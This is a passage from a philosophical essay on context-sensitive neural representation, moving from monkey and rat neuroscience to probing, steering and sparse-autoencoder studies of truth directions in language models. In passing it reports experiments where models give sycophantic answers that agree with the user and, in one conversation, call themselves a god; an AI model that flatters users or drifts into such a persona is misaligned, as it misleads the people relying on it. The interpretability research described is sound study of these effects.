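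On Egan's view, a researcher who studies how monkeys judge direction can gloss an MT neuron's burst as *rightward motion*, and one who studies how they judge distance can gloss it as *near*. Neither gloss has to be the neuron's real content. Context sensitivity causes no difficulty either, because the view can accept the facts about how a neuron's responses vary, however complicated they are. Error is still possible, since the frog's signal, if glossed as *fly*, misrepresents whenever it occurs without a fly. The view also doesn't imply that steam governors have representations, because Egan is describing what theories of cognitive abilities do, not what representation is in general.

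The drawback is that content doesn't explain anything about the animal. When a rat's place cells fire as if it were somewhere else and it runs the wrong way, the cells' causal effects explain the mistake, and "it misrepresented its location" is a convenient summary. In *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, Heemskerk (2025) argues that content is more than a convenient summary in some neuroscience. Heemskerk accepts Egan's two conditions for content to be part of the theory proper. First, scientists must use content to distinguish representational states, so that a change in content would change what the system does or how it does it. Second, some natural relation, rather than the scientist's convenience, must determine the content. According to Heemskerk, a study of face recognition by Chang and Tsao (2017) meets both conditions, because what the brain can itself discriminate and decode limits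 the contents that the researchers can attribute.

In the MT case, suppose a circuit that had used a group of neurons to judge direction began using them to judge distance. The monkey's behaviour would change, and a consumer theorist would say that the content had also changed for that circuit. Egan could describe the same event as a change in causal organisation, without mentioning content. I doubt that an experiment could decide between these descriptions, since both sides would predict the same behaviour. They disagree about whether mentioning distance explains something that the causal description leaves out.

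Even a gloss depends partly on what a system's states track, though. Egan says we could interpret the states as representing Dow Jones share prices only if they tracked the market. So she, like Burnston and Barack, has to say which patterns of response count as tracking.

### If we can choose the contexts

All these strategies allow a response to relate differently to the same thing in different contexts. The main objection is that if we can draw the contexts however we like, every state tracks everything. Suppose someone tosses a coin eight times in one building while a researcher in another records whether a mouse's neuron fires, with these results:

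| Trial | Coin | Neuron | Context, chosen afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | tails | silent | A |
| 2 | tails | fires | B |
| 3 | heads | silent | B |
| 4 | heads | fires | A |
| 5 | tails | silent | A |
| 6 | tails | fires | B |
| 7 | heads | silent | B |
| 8 | heads | fires | A |

If contexts can be defined in any way we like, any neuron can be made to track any sequence of coin tosses, given the context. For example, a neuron that fires on half of the trials with heads and half of those with tails carries no information about the coin. But we can assign a trial to context A if the neuron fires with heads or stays silent with tails, and to context B otherwise. The neuron then fires in context A exactly when the coin lands heads, and in context B exactly when it lands tails.

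These statistics are the same as those for the binary device with evenly split contexts, so a defender of context-sensitive representation has to restrict what can count as a context.

A natural restriction is that the context must be *available to the consumer*. Nothing in the mouse's brain indicates whether a trial is an A or a B, because the mouse would need to know how the coin had landed to work that out. In the binary device, by contrast, C exists before the response, and a consumer could receive it along with R. The restriction also explains what is good about the population strategy for place cells, where the firing itself indicates which enclosure the rat is in.

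But with only a few trials, some available signal may fit the labels by luck. Suppose the mouse's brain contains 100 unrelated signals, each of which is randomly high or low on every trial. The chance that a given signal lines up exactly with A and B over eight trials is 2/2⁸, or 1 in 128. The chance that at least one of the hundred does is

1 − (127/128)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.54.

A researcher who searched through all of them would probably find a "context" in which the neuron tracked the coin.

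This is why the context must also *recur*. Over eight more trials, the lucky signal would have a 1 in 256 chance of continuing to fit. Recurrence matters to the animal as well as the researcher, because a consumer can't learn a rule for a context that occurs only once. Barack similarly warns that functions divided as finely as contexts won't generalise. But we shouldn't require the animal to leave a context and return to it. A rat might visit an enclosure only once and still cross the same spot twenty times, which is enough for its brain to learn and use the new arrangement.

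Recurrence doesn't help if we still define the contexts by the results. The neuron will keep agreeing with the coin on about half of all future trials, so context A, as I defined it, will recur indefinitely. Researchers therefore have to specify the contexts before they see the data, using something other than the neuron's response and the thing it supposedly tracks. They can then test the mapping on new trials.

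Wisniewski (2018), in *Context-Dependence and Context-Invariance in the Neural Coding of Intentional Action*, describes a useful version of such a test for brain scans. Researchers might train a classifier to tell from a person's brain activity whether they intend to add or subtract, using only easy sums, and then test it on difficult ones. If the classifier succeeds, the two contexts share a format. Of the eleven studies of intentions that Wisniewski lists, six made this kind of comparison, and five of those found a shared format in at least some brain regions. If the classifier fails, the mapping may have changed or the data may be too noisy, so to show a change, researchers also need classifiers that succeed on new trials within each context. Wisniewski adds that the field has no systematic way of classifying contexts, which leaves researchers a lot of freedom in choosing them.

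Specifying contexts in advance is a rule about evidence. It can't be part of what makes a state a representation, because rats' place cells presumably represented places before anyone recorded from them. It also isn't sufficient for representation, even if the contexts recur. Suppose a researcher writes down a long random list of As and Bs and keeps it secret. She then uses light to make the neuron fire on heads in the A trials and on tails in the B trials, and keeps it silent otherwise. She fixed the contexts beforehand, they recur, and with the list she can tell from the neuron how the coin landed without error. The mouse doesn't have the list, which works like the key to a simple cipher, so no consumer in its brain can tell from the neuron's firing how the coin landed. Availability to the consumer is therefore the restriction that matters most for representation. Advance specification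 and recurrence help to show that a context is available and that the apparent mapping isn't a coincidence.

Burnston allows researchers to add to the list of an area's functions when they find something unexpected. The danger is that they can then accommodate any strange response in MT by adding another function. His rule of starting from the known functions helps, but a new function should remain provisional until it predicts responses in further trials of the same kind.

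The MT findings differ in how well they meet the availability requirement. Cohen and Newsome's monkeys knew which judgement they had to make, and the change in MT seems to have come from elsewhere in the brain, so information about the task was available to at least some other areas. It is much less clear what signal a consumer could use to determine whether one of Maier and colleagues' neurons was following the stimulus or the monkey's percept, since the switch seemed to depend on small details of the patterns. Until someone identifies such a signal, it seems safer to attribute content to a larger population of neurons than to say that each of these neurons represents the stimulus in some cases and the percept in others.

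## Identifying representations in artificial neural networks

It is hard to tell whether the rest of a brain has the information needed to interpret a context-sensitive neuron. This is easier to investigate in an artificial network, where researchers can record every unit, change any of them exactly, and rerun the same input. The network's connections also normally stay fixed during use, so if its response to the same thing changes, the cause must be something else in the input.

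Most recent experiments use large language models, which are trained to predict the next piece of text. A model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, every layer produces a list of numbers, the activation vector h, and passes it to later layers, which are the consumers of h. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and its h contains 4,096 numbers.

### Probes, interventions and feature dictionaries

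Suppose researchers want to know whether h represents the truth of a statement. They give the model many statements that they have labelled true or false, record h at the end of each one, and train a probe. This consists of a list of weights w and a constant b, and it classifies a statement as true when

w·h + b > 0,

where w·h means multiplying each number in h by its weight and adding the results. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activity. If the probe does well on new statements, researchers call w a "truth direction".

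A probe tests sensitivity, since it shows how well an observer could infer truth from h. It tests invariance only if researchers also try it in contexts it wasn't trained on. It doesn't test functionality, because the probe is not part of the model. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) connects probing with the long tradition of explaining representation as carrying information. If representing something is only carrying information about it, a successful probe is good evidence of representation.

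But information is cheap, as *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) explains. Let s be a sentence and X some property of it. The network computes h from s, so h can't contain more information about X than s does. If no two sentences produce the same activity, one could also work out s from h, so h can't contain less. Therefore

I(X;h) = I(X;s).

The network's activity carries exactly as much information about X as the input text. The paper concludes that researchers should always use the best probe they can build. But a simple probe has an advantage for studying representation, because it shows that the information is in a format that a simple consumer could use.

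Researchers test functionality by intervening on h and seeing how the output changes. They might add a multiple of w to h (steering), replace part of h with activity from another prompt, or remove part of it. This method fits theories on which content depends on a consumer, but it can also mislead. Suppose h has only two numbers, u and v. The first, u, is 1 when X is true and −1 when X is false, but nothing later in the network depends on it. The second, v, is always 0, but the output would change if v did. Activity along the direction halfway between the two axes varies with X, because u does. If we take a false case, (−1, 0), and give it a true case's position along this direction, the activity moves to (0, 1) and the output changes. The network then seems to use this direction to represent X, although X never normally affects the output.

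Makelov and colleagues (2023) called results of this sort "interpretability illusions". In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues argued that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under that definition, and that the illusions found in practice came from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the method. Whoever is right about those cases, the example gives a reason to check that the activity an intervention produces also occurs without it, because the state (0, 1) occurs only under intervention.

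With a feature dictionary, researchers don't have to choose X in advance. They train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild h from a large stock of directions:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed direction, or "feature", and each f measures how active that feature is. For any given token, almost all of the f's are 0. Researchers usually name a feature after the text that activates it most. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) objects that this reveals a correlation, not what the feature does in the network. The practice also resembles Dretske's notion of indication, since researchers look for what is present when the feature is active and assume that it is the same in every context.

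| Method | What it tests | What it leaves open | Account it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Sensitivity, plus invariance if researchers try new contexts | Functionality | Simple tracking view |
| Intervention | Functionality in the contexts tried | Whether the network normally uses the state this way | Consumer-based theories |
| Feature dictionary, named from examples | What is present when a feature is very active | Invariance and functionality | Tracking with a fixed mapping |

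### A probe that does worse than guessing

A hypothetical truth probe classifies 95% of statements correctly in ordinary prompts, but only 10% in prompts where the user has asked the model to give the opposite of every correct answer. In each case, half of the statements are true, so guessing would score 50%.

The information is still there despite the low score. Anyone who knew that a prompt was a reversing one could reverse the probe's output and be right 90% of the time. If the probe makes mistakes equally often on true and false statements, its output carries 0.71 bits about truth in ordinary prompts and 0.53 bits in reversing ones. If both kinds are equally common and we don't know which one we have, the probe is right 52.5% of the time and its output carries about 0.002 bits, as in a noisy version of the binary device.

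A tracking theorist who requires a fixed mapping would deny that the direction represents truth, but would notice that it tracks quite well whether a statement is *the answer that the prompt calls for*. High activity goes with that answer in 95% of ordinary cases and 90% of reversed ones. A defender of the strong stability requirement would agree that the direction doesn't represent truth and would look for another direction that tracks truth in both kinds of prompt. A contextualist like Burnston could say that high activity represents *true* in ordinary prompts and *false* in reversing ones.

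More probing of the same prompts wouldn't decide between them. A better experiment would push h along w and then ask the model two follow-up questions to which the instruction to reverse does not apply. The answer to the first would depend on whether the statement is true. For example, if the statement is that a parcel is in the blue box, the question might be where to look for the parcel. The second would ask whether the statement was the answer the user had called for. The results should depend on how the later layers use the direction.

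| How later layers use the direction | Fact, ordinary prompt | Fact, reversing prompt | Was the statement called for? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As truth, allowing for the prompt | Shifts towards true | Shifts towards false | Shifts towards yes in both |
| As truth, with one fixed rule | Shifts towards true | Shifts towards true | Shifts towards yes, then towards no |
| As the answer called for | No change | No change | Shifts towards yes in both |
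| Not at all | No change | No change | No change |

The result in the top row would support the contextualist, or anyone who requires only a matched readout. It would be a problem for the strong stability requirement, because the model would be using a shifting mapping successfully. If the later layers used one fixed rule, the model would make mistakes about facts in reversing prompts even without an intervention, and we could say that the direction misrepresents those facts. The third result would favour the tracking theorist's alternative content. If the intervention changed nothing, the researcher would be able to decode information that the model doesn't use, at least in these tasks.

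### The word "not"

Real probes do reverse in this way. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", then tested the probes on negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means that the probe ranks every true statement below every false one. Between layers 4 and 10, the probes were nearly perfect on the original kind of statement but had an AUROC of about 0 on the negated kind. In the middle layers, they did well on both.

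To see why, let t be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Suppose, as a simplification, that the relevant activity consists of two numbers:

h = (g·t, k·t·p).

The first depends only on truth. The second depends on truth in a way that reverses under negation. In affirmative statements p is always 1, so both numbers are equally good guides to truth, and the training data can't tell them apart. A probe that separates true from false as widely as possible gives them the weights g and k. Its score on a negated statement is then

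(g² − k²)·t.

This has the wrong sign whenever k is larger than g. Poulis and colleagues estimated the share of truth-related variation in activity along each direction. At layer 7, the share was about 0.1 for the general direction and 0.38 for the one that reverses, so the probe should fail completely. The two shares were about equal at layer 12, and the general direction dominated in the middle layers.

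Poulis and colleagues conclude that probes of the early layers mostly pick up the polarity of the sentence, and that the model has not yet computed truth. The results would also fit a more specific explanation, that the early layers represent *this city is in this country* by a fixed mapping. The product t·p is 1 exactly when the named city is in the named country, whether or not the sentence contains "not". On that explanation, "true" may have been the wrong content to assign to the early state. The later layers could combine this state with the negation to get the truth of the whole sentence. They would then be a consumer that takes context into account, but the study used only probes, so it doesn't show that the later layers compute truth this way.

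Probe results also depend on the wording of the prompt. Poulis and colleagues compared probes trained on bare statements with probes trained on the same statements after the question "Is the following correct?". For simple facts, the two directions were almost at right angles. At some layers, probes trained on bare statements did much worse when the question was added. But the question also made some probes more general. A probe trained on sums with two operations transferred only weakly to facts about cities without the question, but reached an average AUROC of 0.96 with it. No probe did well on every task. One trained on counting over two cities scored 0.57 on counting over five, although a probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82.

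*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that probes trained on simple factual statements also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or", though less well with "or" for some topics. Truth probes can therefore keep working across some changes of context, but a probe that works on statements joined by "and" may still fail on negated ones.

### Conversations that reverse a probe

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) kept the sentence that a probe classifies the same and changed only the earlier conversation. They gave Google's Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions paired with each possible answer, and trained the probe to separate factual from non-factual answers. When an earlier message said that it was "opposite day" and the model had reversed its answers to two examples, the probe's scores also reversed.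 The model's behaviour reversed too, with its accuracy on general questions falling from 99.0% to 11.8%.

The probe may only have learned which answer the model was supposed to give. To rule this out, Lampinen and colleagues trained a new probe on a mixture of ordinary and opposite-day prompts, so that it had to identify factual answers in both. They then replayed a conversation in which a model starts discussing its own consciousness, and another in which it describes the spiritual power of chakras and finally calls itself a god. The new probe still worked on general questions, such as whether sound travels through a vacuum, but on questions about the topic of the conversation it scored non-factual answers higher than factual ones.

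A single signal for the whole conversation can't explain this, because the mapping reversed for some questions and not for others. Any relevant context has to include the topic as well. The direction may instead have a fixed mapping and represent *what the character the model is playing would say*. This fits two further results. The scores switched back and forth with the speaker when the model had to play both sides of an argument about machine consciousness, and they changed much less when it had only written a science-fiction story. Lampinen and colleagues think their results are consistent with role-playing, rather than a change in anything like the model's beliefs. One could test this more directly by giving the model a character who is wrong only about physics. The scores should then reverse for questions about sound in a vacuum but not for questions about chakras.

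The labels for some of the consciousness questions are disputable because they presuppose that the model has no experiences. This problem affects the chakra questions less. In the chakra conversation, the model's own accuracy on chakra questions fell from 77.8% to 0%, while its accuracy on general questions stayed at 95%.

Lampinen and colleagues also tried steering the model along a different direction, one that predicted whether the right answer was "yes". They identified it in the activity just before the model answers. Pushing the activity along this direction made the model say "yes" more often in an empty prompt, but "no" more often after the chakra conversation. After the consciousness conversation, the effect was much the same as in an empty prompt. The chakra result shows that consumers can respond differently to the same change in different contexts. But it doesn't show how the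 model uses the factuality direction, because they identified that direction in activity after the answer.

A representation of truth should be somewhat sensitive to context. "The shop is open" becomes more plausible after "It is noon and the shop opens at nine" and less plausible after "The shop has closed down". In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) measured how probes respond to such supporting and contradicting sentences. The probes responded to them, but often also to sentences that should have made no difference. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) likewise found that relevant context usually changes the activity more than random context does, although random context changes it too.

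Schouten and colleagues also moved the activity for a premise along the probe's direction and found that this shifted a later sentence's position along it. They conclude that these directions are among the causal links through which the model uses earlier text. This is the sort of evidence needed in my imaginary experiment, though it comes from ordinary inference rather than from a case in which the probe reverses.

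### General and specific truth directions

A defender of stability might say that these probes were the wrong ones, and that training on more varied statements would find a direction that always works. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel et al., 2026) gives some support to this view. It tested statements that were true or false by definition, as matters of fact, by logic, within a fiction or about ethics. In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on any one of these kinds worked well on the others. But the probes scored about 0.55, close to chance, on two sorts of lying, one in which the model changed its answer to agree with the user and one in which the user had asked for false statements. A probe trained on all the kinds together, however, did well on every one.

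In the opposite direction, a probe trained on the case where the user had asked for falsehoods scored about 0.28 on the other kinds. Ying and colleagues counted a *true* statement as the lie in this case, because the user expected falsehoods. A probe that had partly picked up literal truth would therefore have learned to treat it as a sign of lying. The reversal came at least partly from these labels, so it needn't mean that the model's activity had changed its meaning.

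Ying and colleagues also explain why comparing the directions of two probes can be misleading. Suppose activity varies a great deal along one axis, with a variance of 100, and hardly at all along another, with a variance of 0.01. One probe has the weights (1, 10) and another has (1, −10). The usual measure of similarity between directions, the cosine, is −0.98, which makes them look almost opposite. But the second axis hardly affects either score. If we weight each axis by its variance, the similarity becomes

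(100 − 1) / (100 + 1) ≈ 0.98,

and the probes will nearly always agree. Across pairs of datasets, the weighted measure accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, and the ordinary cosine for 56%. Poulis and colleagues used the ordinary cosine, so the right angles they found between directions are weaker evidence of a change than the failures of transfer. This is also a good example of why "the same vehicle" should mean the same for a consumer.

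The results for steering are less favourable to the stability requirement. Ying and colleagues extracted one general direction and 14 specific ones from the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. They steered the model along each direction and measured the change in its preference for correct over incorrect answers to 1,024 factual questions, as a difference in log-probability. On average, the specific directions increased this preference by 0.05. The general direction, which best kept its mapping across contexts, reduced it by 0.07.

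These effects are small, and factual questions may favour directions found in factual statements. The general direction also mixes in variation from cases where the model agrees with the user. Still, the experiment shows that high invariance doesn't guarantee the right causal role. Ying and colleagues suggest that a general direction may be just a combination of specific ones that helps researchers monitor the model, while only the specific ones affect its behaviour.

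### Representations that form within a prompt

A language model can also reorganise its activity as it reads. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) arranged unrelated words such as "apple", "bird" and "sand" at random on a square grid. They gave Llama-3.1-8B a long list of words produced by a random walk between neighbours, but not the grid itself. After enough words, the model's average activity for each word formed a similar grid, with neighbours close together. In another experiment, the words were arranged in a ring, with "apple" and "orange" on opposite sides. The model's average activity for these two words was close together at layer 6, as one would expect from their ordinary meanings, but on opposite sides of a ring by layer 26.

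Park and colleagues measured the fit between activity and grid by adding up the squared distances between neighbours:

E = Σ |hᵢ − hⱼ|².

E is the sum of the squared distances between the activity for neighbouring words. If "apple", "car" and "bird" are neighbours in that order and their activity lies at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, E is 1 + 1 = 2. If their activity lies at 0, 2 and 1, E is 4 + 1 = 5. As the model read more words, E fell to its minimum shortly before the model became much better at naming a valid next word.

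Park and colleagues put the days of the week in a new circular order, which the model learned to follow. In the two directions along which activity varied most, the days still formed a ring in the usual order. The new ring appeared in the next two directions. A single population of units can therefore carry a stable mapping and a temporary one at once, and a researcher who looked only at the first two directions would miss the one that the task required.

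It was unclear whether the model could use these temporary structures for anything else. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) calls a representation "inert" in a context if researchers can decode it but it plays no causal role in the model's response. Lepori and colleagues repeated the grid experiment with four models and found the same kind of structure. The models did well when they had to continue the list immediately. They did much worse when a few formatting tokens and an instruction came between the list and the answer, although their activity during the list reflected the grid at least as accurately.

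Lepori and colleagues then added examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the one two steps below it, and asked the models to apply the rule to a new word. The best score was about 40%, on a four-by-four grid. When the prompt instead gave the coordinates of every word, some models scored over 75%, so they could often work out the rule from examples. The main difficulty seems to have been using the grid. The models' internal activity for the words also reflected the grid less well when the words recurred in the examples. Commercial reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, could do the task to some extent, but not reliably.

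On a purely informational account, the models represented the grid in every version of the experiment, while on a consumer-based account, they represented it for continuing the list but mostly not for applying the rule. The consumer-based description is more useful here because it explains why the models succeeded at one task and failed at the other.

### Features whose effects depend on context

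It was clear even before feature dictionaries became common that naming a state after the text that activates it most can be misleading. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) studied one of Google's early language models. The questions from the website Quora that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. The Wikipedia sentences that most activated it were about historical events and began with a date, and the sentences from novels described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Each collection on its own would have suggested a clear but different content for the neuron.

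Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average of 2.5 such patterns per neuron across four collections of text. Readers also found patterns in over 80% of the sets of sentences that most activated a neuron or a randomly chosen direction, compared with 14% of random sets. So an impressive pattern isn't good evidence that a direction is special. These patterns arise partly because each collection occupies its own region of the space of activity, where similar sentences lie close together, so the most extreme sentences in any direction tend to resemble one another.

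Feature dictionaries were meant to provide units whose meanings were more consistent. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, tested whether a feature has consistent effects. They used three dictionaries for Google's Gemma-2-2B, each with about 65,000 features. When they removed a feature, the immediate change in h was always along the same direction. They then ran the later layers and recorded the change in the model's score for every possible next token. If a feature had one fixed effect, these changes would also all point the same way.

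The effects of removing a feature were rarely consistent across prompts, especially for features involved in tasks whose answer depends on the prompt. In one task, the model reads a random series of words, reaches a repeated phrase and has to copy the word that followed it the first time. Removing a feature that helps with the copying might lower the score of "river" in one prompt and "candle" in another. Because these effects involve different words, Hoang and colleagues' measure of consistency, the average cosine between effects, would be about 0, even though the feature does the same job each time. Hoang and colleagues compare such features to pointers in a computer program, which give the location of a value instead of the value itself.

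Removing whole groups of these features confirmed that they matter. In a task where the model had to learn labels for combinations of words from the prompt, removing 9 features lowered accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Removing 9 similarly active control features left it at 93.6% on average. The effect was much smaller for some tasks and dictionaries. In one case, accuracy fell only to 95.7%, compared with 98.3% when control features were removed.

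Features associated with stored facts, such as which country a city is in, had more orderly effects, but these effects usually still varied along several directions. So a feature can be functional without having the same effect in every context. As with the bees' dance, the consumer combines the state with something else. A defender of stability could reasonably reply that the job of copying is stable, but that is stability in the state's role rather than in its effects.

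Looking at several features together may not restore a fixed mapping. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) presents preliminary evidence that the amount of change in the set of active features does not track how much a text's meaning changes for a human reader. This counts against the idea that we can tell what a model represents by listing its active features, but not against the claim that some features represent something.

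### Criteria for representation in language models

*Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses three criteria for representation that the philosopher Harding proposed in 2023. The model's activity must carry information about a property Z, the model must use that information to perform its task, and the activity must be able to misrepresent Z. The paper rejects the third criterion. Harding, like Shea, wants representation to explain success and misrepresentation to explain failure, but the paper argues that neither explains anything alone, so we don't need misrepresentation to tell whether a state represents something.

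Asking when a state would be *wrong* is a good way to find out what it represents, even though an accurate state helps only if the system uses it properly. In my reversing prompts, high activity for a false statement would be an error if the direction represented truth by its usual mapping, but correct if it represented the answer called for. Unless we ask whether this activity is an error, we have no reason to choose between the two contents.

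The paper also objects that Harding's criteria make representation relative to a task, so claims about representation become less general. This is a drawback, but we may have to accept it if models can use a state for one task and not for another, as Lepori and colleagues found. If a state works across many tasks, researchers can report that as a discovery.

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), by the philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein, gives four standards for saying that a model's activity represents its beliefs: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Coherence requires, for instance, that the model's confidence in a statement fit with its confidence in the negation. Many structures in a model may approximately pass this test, so coherence alone is not enough. Uniformity requires the representation to work in the same way across domains. It is a moderate version of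 the stability requirement, because it comes in degrees and Herrmann and Levinstein expect actual models to fall somewhere in the middle.

My imaginary probe does well on accuracy in ordinary prompts but badly on uniformity. Ying and colleagues' steering results show that uniformity and use can also conflict. Uniformity is valuable to someone who wants to detect a model's beliefs in new situations, but the model itself might work without it, using several specific representations instead of one that covers everything.

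The evidence should also *identify* the representation, meaning that only one candidate fits the evidence. A probe trained only on affirmative statements about cities does not meet this requirement. Adding negated statements rules out some rival contents, and interventions can rule out directions that carry the information but have no effect. Like specifying contexts in advance, though, identifiability is a requirement on evidence and not part of what makes a state a representation.

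Terms like "truth", "belief" and "honesty" come from the way people ordinarily explain one another's behaviour, and a model's activity may not divide up along the same lines. If a change of prompt can reverse a "truth direction", the label may only have been a projection of a human concept onto the model. Lampinen and colleagues give a related warning that a direction can match a concept in some contexts without having that meaning in all of them.

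Context sensitivity is a good reason to distrust labels that rest on a single kind of prompt, but not to conclude that the activity represents nothing. Neuroscientists who called MT a motion area had to revise that label when they found that it also responds to depth, but they could still hold that MT represents features of the visual scene. Similarly, *this city is in this country* may be a better label than "true" for a direction in Llama's early layers. Researchers could test this by intervening on the direction and asking the model where the city is.
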